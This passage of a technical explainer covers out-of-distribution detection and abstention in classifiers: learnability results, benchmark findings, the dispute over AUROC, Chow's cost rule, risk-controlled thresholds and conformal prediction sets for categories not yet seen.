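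Training on so few categories does little to make a network learn varied features, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both known and novel images, and tested it on further images from the same sources. A real detector is never trained on the novel images, so the oracle's result estimates the best that any score could do with those features, although a more flexible classifier might separate them better than a linear one. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories outside the 1,000, even the oracle made mistakes. Its error, measured as 1 minus the AUROC, was more than 5% for the largest network, a ViT-G/14 pretrained on internet-scale data.

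Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Only some directions in feature space distinguish a particular kind of novel input, and the others add noise to the distance. When the researchers used the novel images themselves to decide how many directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of living things). Developers therefore can't choose the directions in advance unless they know what kind of novel input will arrive.

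*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap with a different signal, the change in a network's output when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled novel examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known data closed the gap. In one setting, where the novel inputs were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The network therefore often contains the information needed to recognize a novel input, but known examples alone are not enough to identify that information.

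Li and colleagues tested scores based on logits and probabilities on 14 ImageNet networks, with unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. When the score was the highest softmax probability, a threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, a rate called the FPR95. The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy (the spread of the probabilities) were also above 60%. Larger networks did better but still performed poorly. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the softmax score was 83% with ResNet-18 and 56% with the larger ViT-G/14.

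Two further tests show both kinds of confusion. The networks were unusually uncertain about the many ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, and the AUROC for telling these known images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The networks also labeled photographs of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet category, so confidently that all the logit-based scores performed close to chance.

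In a language experiment, BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on its own test data. Every score accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This result is harder to interpret because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data. The shift is therefore covariate shift, and accepting a pair is a mistake only if BART then labels it wrongly.

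### Why the usual remedies fall short

If a network misses unfamiliar inputs because it has never seen any, the natural remedy is to include some in its training. Li and colleagues trained a network on two known categories, keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra category of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra category, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

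A larger experiment by Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, supports the same conclusion. In one of their tests, the known categories were some breeds of hunting dog, the training examples from outside those categories were other breeds, and the new categories were other four-legged animals. They compared ordinary training, training with an extra "other" category, and training with the entropic open-set loss, a form of outlier exposure. For all three, the score was the highest softmax probability.

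| Training | AUROC, outside categories seen in training | AUROC, new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Known categories only | 0.702 | 0.773 |
| Extra "other" category | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 0.918 | 0.818 |

Both remedies greatly improved detection of new photographs from the outside categories used in training. For categories the network had never seen, the extra category made detection slightly worse, and the entropic loss improved it by less than 0.05. A developer who tests only on outside categories used in training would therefore overestimate the benefit.

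Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, also makes it less able to recognize familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most novel categories, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs it had trained on as outliers. When known categories appeared in unfamiliar forms, such as blurred images, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than the first network's.

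Others propose measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's own weights. Developers can estimate it by training several networks and checking how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as training data grows. With unlimited data it would vanish, even though novel inputs would still exist. In a small demonstration with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

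Generative models seem to avoid the problem because they learn what known data look like instead of how to separate categories. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds that an input x is novel depend on a ratio:

odds of novel = [p(x | novel) ÷ p(x | known)] × [share of novel inputs ÷ share of known inputs]

A generative model trained on known data supplies only p(x | known). Li and colleagues use two bell curves to show that a worse model of the known data can therefore be a better detector of novel data. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with known data centred on 0 and novel data on 2. A model that describes the known data perfectly treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left of 0 treats larger values as less familiar, which happens to be the right rule here, and its AUROC is 0.92.

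The same conflict appears in real networks. Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a generative model of the features, and when Li and colleagues deliberately made that model fit the known data less well, it detected ImageNet-OOD better. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, failed badly on Textures because it could reconstruct the patterns accurately without having trained on them. Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. If a training set has equal numbers of images from 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that tracks each breed's share of its species gives each dog breed a hundredth of the density of a cat breed, so it would treat every dog as less familiar than any cat.

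Pretraining on many categories helps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the network learns more varied features. But some of the largest gains on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD's images, so those networks had already seen the categories that were meant to be new.

### What theory rules out

Li and colleagues criticize particular families of methods, while *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what any method could achieve. It considers a collection of possible situations, each with one distribution of known inputs and one of novel inputs. The method is trained only on labelled examples of the known inputs. Detection is learnable if a single method works in every situation in the collection, meaning that its average error approaches the lowest error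 possible with the available decision rules as the number of examples grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible situation, except in trivial cases such as a set of rules that all accept the same inputs. The difficulty arises when the two distributions overlap, so that the same input could be known or novel. Let α be the share of novel inputs that the system will meet in use. Detection is learnable only if, for every α:

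lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on known inputs + α × lowest error on novel inputs

The left side uses a single rule for both kinds of input, while the right side lets each kind have its own best rule. Suppose 20% of known inputs and 30% of novel inputs fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them, and the system handles everything else perfectly. A rule that accepts the region makes no errors on known inputs, and a rule that rejects it makes none on novel inputs, so the right side is zero. A single rule must either accept the region, with an error of 0.3α, or reject it, with an error of 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when α is below 40%, but the training data contain no novel inputs, so the system cannot learn α or the region's location from them.

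Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that novelty detection can be learned, even when known and novel inputs never overlap. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a method's set of possible rules. It is the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for a method to learn from examples. But if the rules can reject any given point and can also accept infinitely many points, novelty detection is not learnable across all situations without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty remains even without a threshold.

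Their positive results hold only for restricted versions of the problem. For standard fully connected networks, when known and novel data do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size technically meet this condition, but no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. If the collection contains only finitely many known distributions, detection is learnable when one rule can be nearly optimal for the known data and for every kind of novel data that might appear with it. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

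### When detection is learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri's *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends both the negative and the positive results. It disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough to make OOD detection learnable whenever a perfect rule exists. In the counterexample, each candidate rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The set of rules is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1, but no finite sample of known numbers is enough to identify the excluded number.

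They also show that the general guarantee is weak when the only assumption is that known and novel data never overlap. For any learning method, there is some situation where the expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. If 10% of inputs are novel, the expected error in that situation is at least 9%, compared with 10% for accepting every input without a detector.

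A guarantee is possible if every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every possible known input, and the developer knows τ. The method accepts an input if it lies within τ of any training example and rejects it otherwise. No novel input is that close, so the only possible errors are rejections of known inputs, and these become rarer as training examples are added.

How many training examples the method needs depends on the region that the known data occupy. Each example covers the area within a distance τ of it. If the region can be no wider than some fixed limit, developers can calculate one number of examples that will almost certainly cover 99% of any such region. This is called uniform learnability, because the same amount of data is enough in every case. If the region can be any size, no single number is enough for all cases. But developers can keep adding examples from a particular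 region and stop once nearly every new one falls in an area already covered. This is called non-uniform learnability, because the method works for every region but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

| Assumption about known and novel data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | Not in general | Not in general |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
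| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the known region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| They never coincide, the known region is convex, and the known data have a density | Yes | Not in general, even if the known region has a limited size |

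The condition on gradual change matters for novel categories that lie very close to known ones. If the density of novel data cannot rise abruptly, sufficiently small balls around known examples contain little novel data. The convex case fails when nearly all the known data lie on the edge of the region. If they lie on a circle, for example, joining any finite number of examples with straight lines produces a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners.

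These results weaken the claim that detection is impossible in theory, but they don't guarantee that a given detector works. The developer has to know τ and may need an enormous number of examples. If the known data are spread evenly over a square with sides of 10τ, covering 99% of it takes at least 32 balls of radius τ. For the equivalent region in 10 dimensions, the minimum is about 3.9 billion, although real data often occupy a much smaller part of the space. Unfamiliar inputs must also be far from the known data in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats may differ clearly in photographs, but their features almost coincided in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

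### How well detectors do in practice

Benchmark results are also evidence against the pessimists' view, and they are best when novel inputs are very different from known ones. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reached an AUROC of 0.967 and an FPR95 of 18% on Textures. On NINCO, whose novel categories are closer to ImageNet's, the same detector's AUROC fell to 0.842 and its FPR95 rose to 61%. Such detectors compare an image with the names of the known categories and with a list of other names, which gives them information about possible novel inputs that the classifiers in Li and colleagues' argument lack.

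Detection of new categories that resemble known ones was still weak in late 2026. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.77 for four scores with a ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, which derives from the hard set of Vaze and colleagues. At the usual threshold, the scores accepted 68% to 81% of the novel images as known.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds an even harder test from labelling errors in ImageNet itself. Its 655 photographs carried an ImageNet label but showed something outside the dataset's 1,000 categories, such as a fish called a Denison barb that had been labelled an electric ray. Because the images come from the same source as the known ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in how the photographs look. The best combination of eight classifiers and 21 scores still accepted 64% of the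 novel images. Even when vision-language models were included, no combination accepted fewer than 51%.

The same method can get quite different results in two papers. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70% for the highest softmax probability with a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist images, while *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 43%. Different trained weights or a different selection of images could explain the gap. In the second paper, OpenMax did better than the highest softmax probability, with an FPR95 of 25%.

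### The dispute over AUROC

Part of the disagreement about how well detectors work is about the measure, AUROC. AUROC measures whether novel inputs score higher than known ones, but not whether the system labels the known ones correctly. In the earlier example with 20 animals and 5 airplanes, the AUROC would still be 0.96 if the classifier had mislabelled six of the animals with the lowest scores, calling cats dogs.

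Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside AUROC does not fully solve this. Two systems can have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but in one the mislabelled animals are those that look unfamiliar, so a threshold removes them. In the other, the threshold removes correctly labelled animals and keeps the mistakes. *OpenAUC* (2022) therefore proposes a combined measure:

OpenAUC = probability that a random known input gets the right label and a random novel input gets a higher unfamiliarity score

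With the six mislabelled animals, only 66 of the 100 pairs of an animal and an airplane meet both conditions, so OpenAUC is 0.66.

Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" AUROC for open-set work and use the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve instead. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of novel inputs that it accepts. In the example, at a threshold of 0.35, the system accepts and correctly labels 60% of known inputs and accepts no airplanes. At 0.55, it accepts and correctly labels 65% of known inputs but also accepts one airplane in five.

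Their own results show why the choice matters. In the test below, the known categories were dog breeds, and the novel ones included vehicles and food. The last three columns give the share of known images that each system accepted and labelled correctly, at thresholds that let through 10%, 1% and 0.1% of novel images.

| Training and score | AUROC | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic open-set loss, maximum logit | 0.979 | 67% | 50% | 21% |
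| Extra "other" category, maximum logit | 0.968 | 65% | 48% | 2% |
| Entropic open-set loss, OpenMax | 0.954 | 67% | 59% | 36% |

OpenMax has the lowest AUROC of the three systems but is clearly the best choice when almost no novel images can be allowed through. The system with the extra category is almost useless at the strictest threshold.

Researchers who reject AUROC don't agree on a replacement. Some report the area under the OSCR curve, but Bisgin and colleagues object that the curves of different methods can end at different points. A curve ends early if many inputs share the maximum confidence, because no threshold can then reach a very low rate of accepted novel inputs. *GHOST* (2025) adds a measure at one point on the curve, which is the share of novel inputs the system accepts when it is allowed to lose 5% of its ordinary accuracy. Van den Bergh and colleagues also use operational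 open-set accuracy, which fixes the threshold on separate validation data before the test, as a working system would have to. *SmoothOperator* (2026) rejects that measure because choosing the threshold requires a stand-in set of unknown images, often from a different dataset. It instead reports accuracy at the point where the system accepts 5% of novel inputs.

AUROC is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well a score separates known inputs from novel ones, which is why van den Bergh and colleagues report it. In object detection, a system must find objects in an image before labelling them, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that neither AUROC nor FPR95 counts unknown objects that the system fails to find. A system could therefore score well on both while overlooking an unfamiliar obstacle in the road.

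No performance measure can correct for a faulty test set. Balachandran obtained an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on a collection of scanned documents because the supposedly novel category, memos, had been in the training data, and the detector correctly classified them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. His check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged only one, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair, so the mistake seems uncommon in them. People also have difficulty judging which inputs fit no known category. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that, of 474 images that earlier reviewers had placed outside all ImageNet categories, 42% did contain an object from one of them.

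### Inputs chosen to evade detection

All these detection rates are averages over images that nobody chose to defeat the detector being tested. An adversary who wants a novel input to pass as known can choose inputs for that purpose, and needs only one to be accepted. If a detector accepts 20% of novel inputs, someone who knows nothing about it and submits ten independent, randomly chosen novel inputs has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Someone who can see which inputs the system accepts can do better than chance.

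Selection alone can make a test much harder. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe an earlier collection, ImageNet-O, whose makers kept only images that belonged to none of the 1,000 ImageNet categories but that a ResNet-50 had confidently placed in one. The images were ordinary, unaltered photographs. An adversary who can also alter an input has more options, as the fooling images used to test OpenMax show.

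The distance-based guarantee would hold against an adversary as long as every input they could produce stayed more than τ from the known data. If the detector measures distance between features, an adversary can get around this by altering a novel input so that its features move close to those of a known category while it still looks plainly novel to a person. An adversary may also alter known inputs to look novel, so that reviewers of rejected cases have too many to examine. Developers who expect either attack need to test the detector on inputs chosen to defeat it, and a good result covers only the attack methods they tried.

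## Setting the threshold for abstaining

The right threshold for abstaining depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1970 for the case where every input belongs to a known category.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and abstaining costs c, perhaps because a person then has to examine the input. If the most probable category has probability p, answering is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − p. Answering is the cheaper choice when that cost is no greater than c:

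answer if 1 − p ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c

If an error is ten times as bad as abstaining, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%. At a top probability of 95%, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than c, so the system should answer. At 85%, the expected loss is 0.15, so it should abstain. If an error is a hundred times as bad as abstaining, the threshold rises to 99%. With two categories, the top probability is never below 50%, so a system should always answer if abstaining is at least half as bad as an error.

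*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of categories and allows c to differ from one input to the next. If errors also have different costs, the system compares c with the lowest expected cost of any answer. Suppose that missing a tumour costs 1, a false alarm costs 0.2 and sending the scan to a radiologist costs 0.1. The system should then report "no tumour" if the probability of a tumour is at most 10%, report "tumour" if it is at least 50%, and abstain in between.

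The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that they are never known exactly in practice. If a network reports 95% for answers that are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss from each answer is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining when c is 0.1. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when c is 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the network only has to place each input on the correct side of the threshold.

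### The risk-coverage curve

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where nobody can easily say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one mistake. They instead describe a system by two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

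selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

Each threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets two wrong, its sixth and tenth most confident answers. If it answers all ten, its risk is 20%. If it abstains on the least confident one, the risk falls to 11% (one error in nine). At 60% coverage the risk rises to 17%, because one of the six remaining answers is wrong, and at 50% it falls to zero.

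The shape of the curve depends on the score. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the highest softmax probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout. The curve depends only on how the score ranks the inputs, so the score doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

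Two systems are hard to compare if they answer different shares of their inputs. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has both models answer the same share of questions.

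### Calibrating a threshold to a target risk

A developer may want to promise that no more than 1% of the answers will be wrong. A threshold that gave a 1% error rate on some test examples is not enough, because those examples may have been unusually easy. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method adds a margin for this. It takes a trained network, a target risk, a small permitted chance of failure δ, and a set of labelled examples not used in training.

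For a candidate threshold, the method counts the n examples that the system would answer and the k that it would get wrong. It then calculates b, the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few mistakes:

sum from j = 0 to k of [n! ÷ (j! (n − j)!)] × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

The left side is the probability of making k errors or fewer in n answers if the true error rate is b. If b is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold; if not, it tries a stricter one. Each extra threshold adds another chance of a misleading result due to luck, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it will try. It halves the list of candidates each time, so 5,000 examples require only 13 attempts.

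The margin matters most when there are few examples. If a system answers 100 examples without an error and δ is 5%, b is still 3% for one fixed threshold. Certifying a 1% error rate takes at least 299 answers without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 images to set each threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ at 0.1%.

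| Target risk | Share of test images answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% |

The error rate stayed below the target every time. Reducing the target from 5% to 1% meant giving up answers to about 17% of the images.

Later work extends the method. *Learn then Test* (2021) also uses a binomial bound to control the error rate among answered inputs, as part of a general framework for controlling risk. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply similar bounds to language models, and their method returns no threshold if none meets the target. A bound on risk doesn't guarantee that the system will answer many inputs, so *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk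 Control* (2026) certifies the risk and the probability of answering together.

All of this assumes that the examples used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as the inputs the system later receives. Novel inputs violate this assumption. Suppose the classifier with the 1% target receives 10,000 images, of which 1,000 belong to no known category. It answers about 7,070 of the 9,000 known images, with about 70 errors, and 500 of the novel images, all incorrectly. The error rate among its answers is then about 7.5%, although its performance on known images has not changed.

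### Adding the cost of answering a novel input

Chow's rule can be extended to cover this case. Let q be the probability that the input is novel, and let p now be the top probability on the assumption that the input is known. Misclassifying a known input still costs 1 and abstaining still costs c. Answering a novel input, which is always an error, costs m. The system should abstain if

q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − p) > c

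The first term is the expected cost of answering a novel input, and the second is the expected cost of misclassifying a known one. If q is zero, Chow's rule remains. With m at 1 and c at 0.1, the rule gives these decisions for four photographs, using invented probabilities:

| Photograph | q | p | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 1% | 98% | 0.03 | Answer |
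| Blurred animal, cat or dog | 1% | 55% | 0.46 | Abstain |
| Horse from an unusual angle | 2% | 94% | 0.08 | Answer |
| Airplane | 60% | 94% | 0.62 | Abstain |

The horse and the airplane need opposite decisions, but both have a top probability of 94%, so any confidence threshold accepts both or rejects both. A threshold on q alone doesn't work either, because the blurred animal is no more likely to be novel than the clear cat.

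Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a rule of this kind has the lowest possible expected cost. Dividing the inequality by 1 − q and rearranging it gives a version close to theirs:

(1 − p) + (m − c) × q/(1 − q) > c

If q is the probability that the input is novel, the odds that it is novel are q/(1 − q). These odds depend on how common such an input is among novel data compared with known data, and a model trained only on known categories cannot provide that ratio.

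They also show why confidence is a poor substitute for q. Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 30% cat, 3% dog, 2% horse and 65% something unlisted. A classifier that knows only the three animals has to divide 100% among them, so even if it has learned their proportions perfectly, it reports 86% cat. It reports the same figure for an image that has an 86% chance of being a cat and no chance of being something unlisted. If all known categories are equally likely, the reported confidence is the same whether the chance of novelty is 1% or 99%. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for any confidence threshold, there is some situation where it disagrees with the best rule.

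The joint rule requires an estimate of q. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can learn the best rule from known examples alone. Fang and colleagues found much the same for novelty detection itself. Both *SCOD* and Narasimhan and colleagues propose also learning from an unlabelled mixture of known and novel inputs, such as those a system collects in use. When developers have only known examples, Narasimhan and colleagues propose combining an existing confidence score with an existing novelty score.

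A simpler option is to give each score its own threshold and answer only if the input passes both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared this with using a single score. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly labelled with the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. When the novel images were very different from the known ones, the highest softmax probability alone gave an F1 of 57.0, and adding the best second score raised it to 59.2. When the novel images resembled the known ones, adding a second score raised F1 only from 67.4 to 67.7.

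Those figures favour two thresholds, because the researchers chose the best pair after seeing the test data, and the best pair can never do worse than one threshold. A second experiment is a fairer test. They set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel inputs and then tested the system with handwritten digits as the novel inputs:

| Scores used | F1, thresholds set in advance | F1, best thresholds for the test |
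|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Novelty only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Two thresholds still did best, but the gain was smaller than the loss from setting them on the wrong kind of novel input.

### When novel inputs are rare

The probability q also depends on how often novel inputs arrive. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 2% of them novel. Its detector catches 80% of the novel inputs and falsely flags 5% of the known ones. The detector's rates correspond to an FPR95 of 20%, the same as in the example with airplanes and animals.

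The detector flags 160 of the 200 novel inputs and misses the other 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 known inputs, so only about a quarter of the 650 flagged inputs are novel.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines them, are shares of the novel inputs and of the known inputs taken separately. Neither depends on how common novel inputs are, and neither does the AUROC. The meaning of a flag does:

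| Novel inputs among 10,000 | Novel inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Share of flags that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of known and novel images is therefore a poor guide to what share of flags will be genuine in use. When 2% of images are novel, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.6%, with no drop in the catch rate, for half of the flags to be genuine. Many detectors are also worse than the one in the example. The best of the four scores tested on SSB-hard, whose novel categories resemble the known ones, accepted 68% of novel images as known. In the example, it would catch 64 of the 200 novel images, and only 12% of its flags would be genuine.

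A flag that is usually wrong can still justify abstaining. If a quarter of flagged inputs are novel, the expected loss from answering one is at least 0.25 (with m = 1), well above a loss of 0.1 for abstaining. Recording every flagged input as novel would be wrong three times out of four, so recording needs a stricter threshold or a further check. If only 3% of flagged inputs are novel and the classifier is 98% confident, the expected loss from answering is about 0.05, so the system should answer despite the flag.

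### Scoring the risk of the decision already made

A system with a fixed threshold can also estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong and send the most doubtful ones for review. HolUE learns to do this from past errors, while its developers' newer method, MPRisk, calculates the risk of each type of error directly. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, start from a probability for each known category and a probability P(0) that the input belongs to none of them. The relevant risks depend on what the system has done:

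- If it accepted the input, the risk of having accepted a novel input is P(0), and the risk of a wrong label is the sum of the probabilities of all the other known categories.
- If it rejected the input, the risk of having rejected a known one is 1 − P(0).

With equal costs, these add up to the probability that the decision is wrong, which is the quantity that Chow's rule compares with c.

This calculation fails for a badly blurred photograph of a known person. The blur moves the photograph's features far from those of everyone on the list, so P(0) is close to 1 and the mistaken rejection looks safe. MPRisk addresses this with its "mixed prior", which treats the known people as separate categories and the unknown people as a continuous range of possible identities. A sharp photograph of a stranger fits only a narrow part of that range, while a blurred photograph fits much of it. The method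 adds a penalty when it rejects a photograph that fits no particular unknown identity. It then takes a weighted sum of the three risks and the penalty, with weights chosen on separate validation data.

The researchers measured how well each score put wrong decisions ahead of right ones, on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Test (share of novel inputs accepted) | HolUE | MPRisk, equal weights | MPRisk, tuned weights |
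|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, IJB-C (20%) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Whales and dolphins (10%) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Voices (5%) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Customer requests (10%) | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Yahoo Answers questions (10%) | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.66 |

On the nine benchmarks, the tuned version was clearly better than HolUE on five and clearly worse on one, Yahoo Answers. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from the tuning. Removing the penalty for vague rejections lowered the score on voices from 0.89 to 0.82, but on faces only from 0.91 to 0.90. Equal weights would make sense if the calculated probabilities were accurate and the aim were to find the most likely errors. Their poor results suggest that the probabilities are often wrong, although the weights were also tuned for F1 and not for the number of errors.

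Nearly all the errors on Yahoo Answers were rejections of known topics, so the tuning put little weight on the opposite error, accepting novel questions. The AUROC for detecting these wrongly accepted questions was 0.20, far worse than chance. If they became more common, the system would send the wrong cases for review. Erlygin and colleagues did not test how the system performs when the mix of inputs changes after tuning.

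### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction works with any classifier and replaces its single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the common version, the developer holds back some labelled examples and scores how badly each one's true label fits, for instance as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave that label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

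The guarantee holds if the new input and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.60, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. A photograph with 94% for cat gets the set {cat}. One with 49.5% each for cat and dog gets {cat, dog}. One with 36% for cat, 33% for dog and 31% for horse gets an empty set, because no label fits it as well as the true label fit most of the held-back examples.

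An empty set can indicate an ambiguous input as well as a novel one, depending on the accuracy of the classifier. If the classifier is so accurate that the cut-off falls to 0.03, a label needs a probability of at least 97% to be included, so the photograph that could equally be a cat or a dog gets an empty set. A novel input can also get a non-empty set. With a cut-off of 0.60, the airplane that the classifier calls a cat with 94% confidence gets the set {cat}. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of novelty, while in *Learn then Test* it only means that the system abstains.

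The guarantee also fails if the true label isn't on the list. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of prediction sets containing the true label can't exceed the share of inputs from categories the system has already seen. If half of all new inputs belong to new categories, sets with a nominal 90% guarantee contain the true label at most 50% of the time.

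### Testing for a category not yet seen

Xie and colleagues' remedy begins with the categories that appear exactly once in the existing data. If the next input belongs to a new category, it will become one of these single examples itself. When M existing categories have one example each, the new input would be one of M + 1 such examples among n + 1 in total, and by symmetry it is equally likely to occupy any place in the sequence. This gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the category is new:

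p-value = (M + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

In a collection of 1,000 photographs in which 49 people appear only once, the p-value is 50/1,001, or about 5%. The calculation is closely related to the Good–Turing estimate, a 1953 method for estimating the probability that the next animal caught belongs to an unrecorded species.

So far, the p-value is the same for every new input. To make it depend on the photograph itself, the method trains a detector on the people who appear at least twice and scores each photograph by how much it resembles theirs. It then counts only the single examples that score at least as high as the new photograph. If nine of the 49 do, the p-value falls to 10/1,001, or about 1%, which is stronger evidence that the person is already in the collection.

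If the p-value for the hypothesis that the category is new falls below a set level, the system returns an ordinary conformal set. Otherwise it adds a "joker", a symbol that stands for every category not yet seen, so {Anna, joker} means "Anna or someone new". If a second test rejects the opposite hypothesis, that the category has already appeared, the system returns the joker alone. The two tests and the conformal set share the total permitted error, say 10%.

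Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities with a target of 80%. Ordinary conformal sets missed the target when the collection was small and many faces were new, while the new method met it at every collection size. The new method added the joker more often than new faces appeared, because it could not always tell a new face from a known one. The version that worked best uses the data to decide how to divide the permitted error, and it has no proven guarantee for finite samples.

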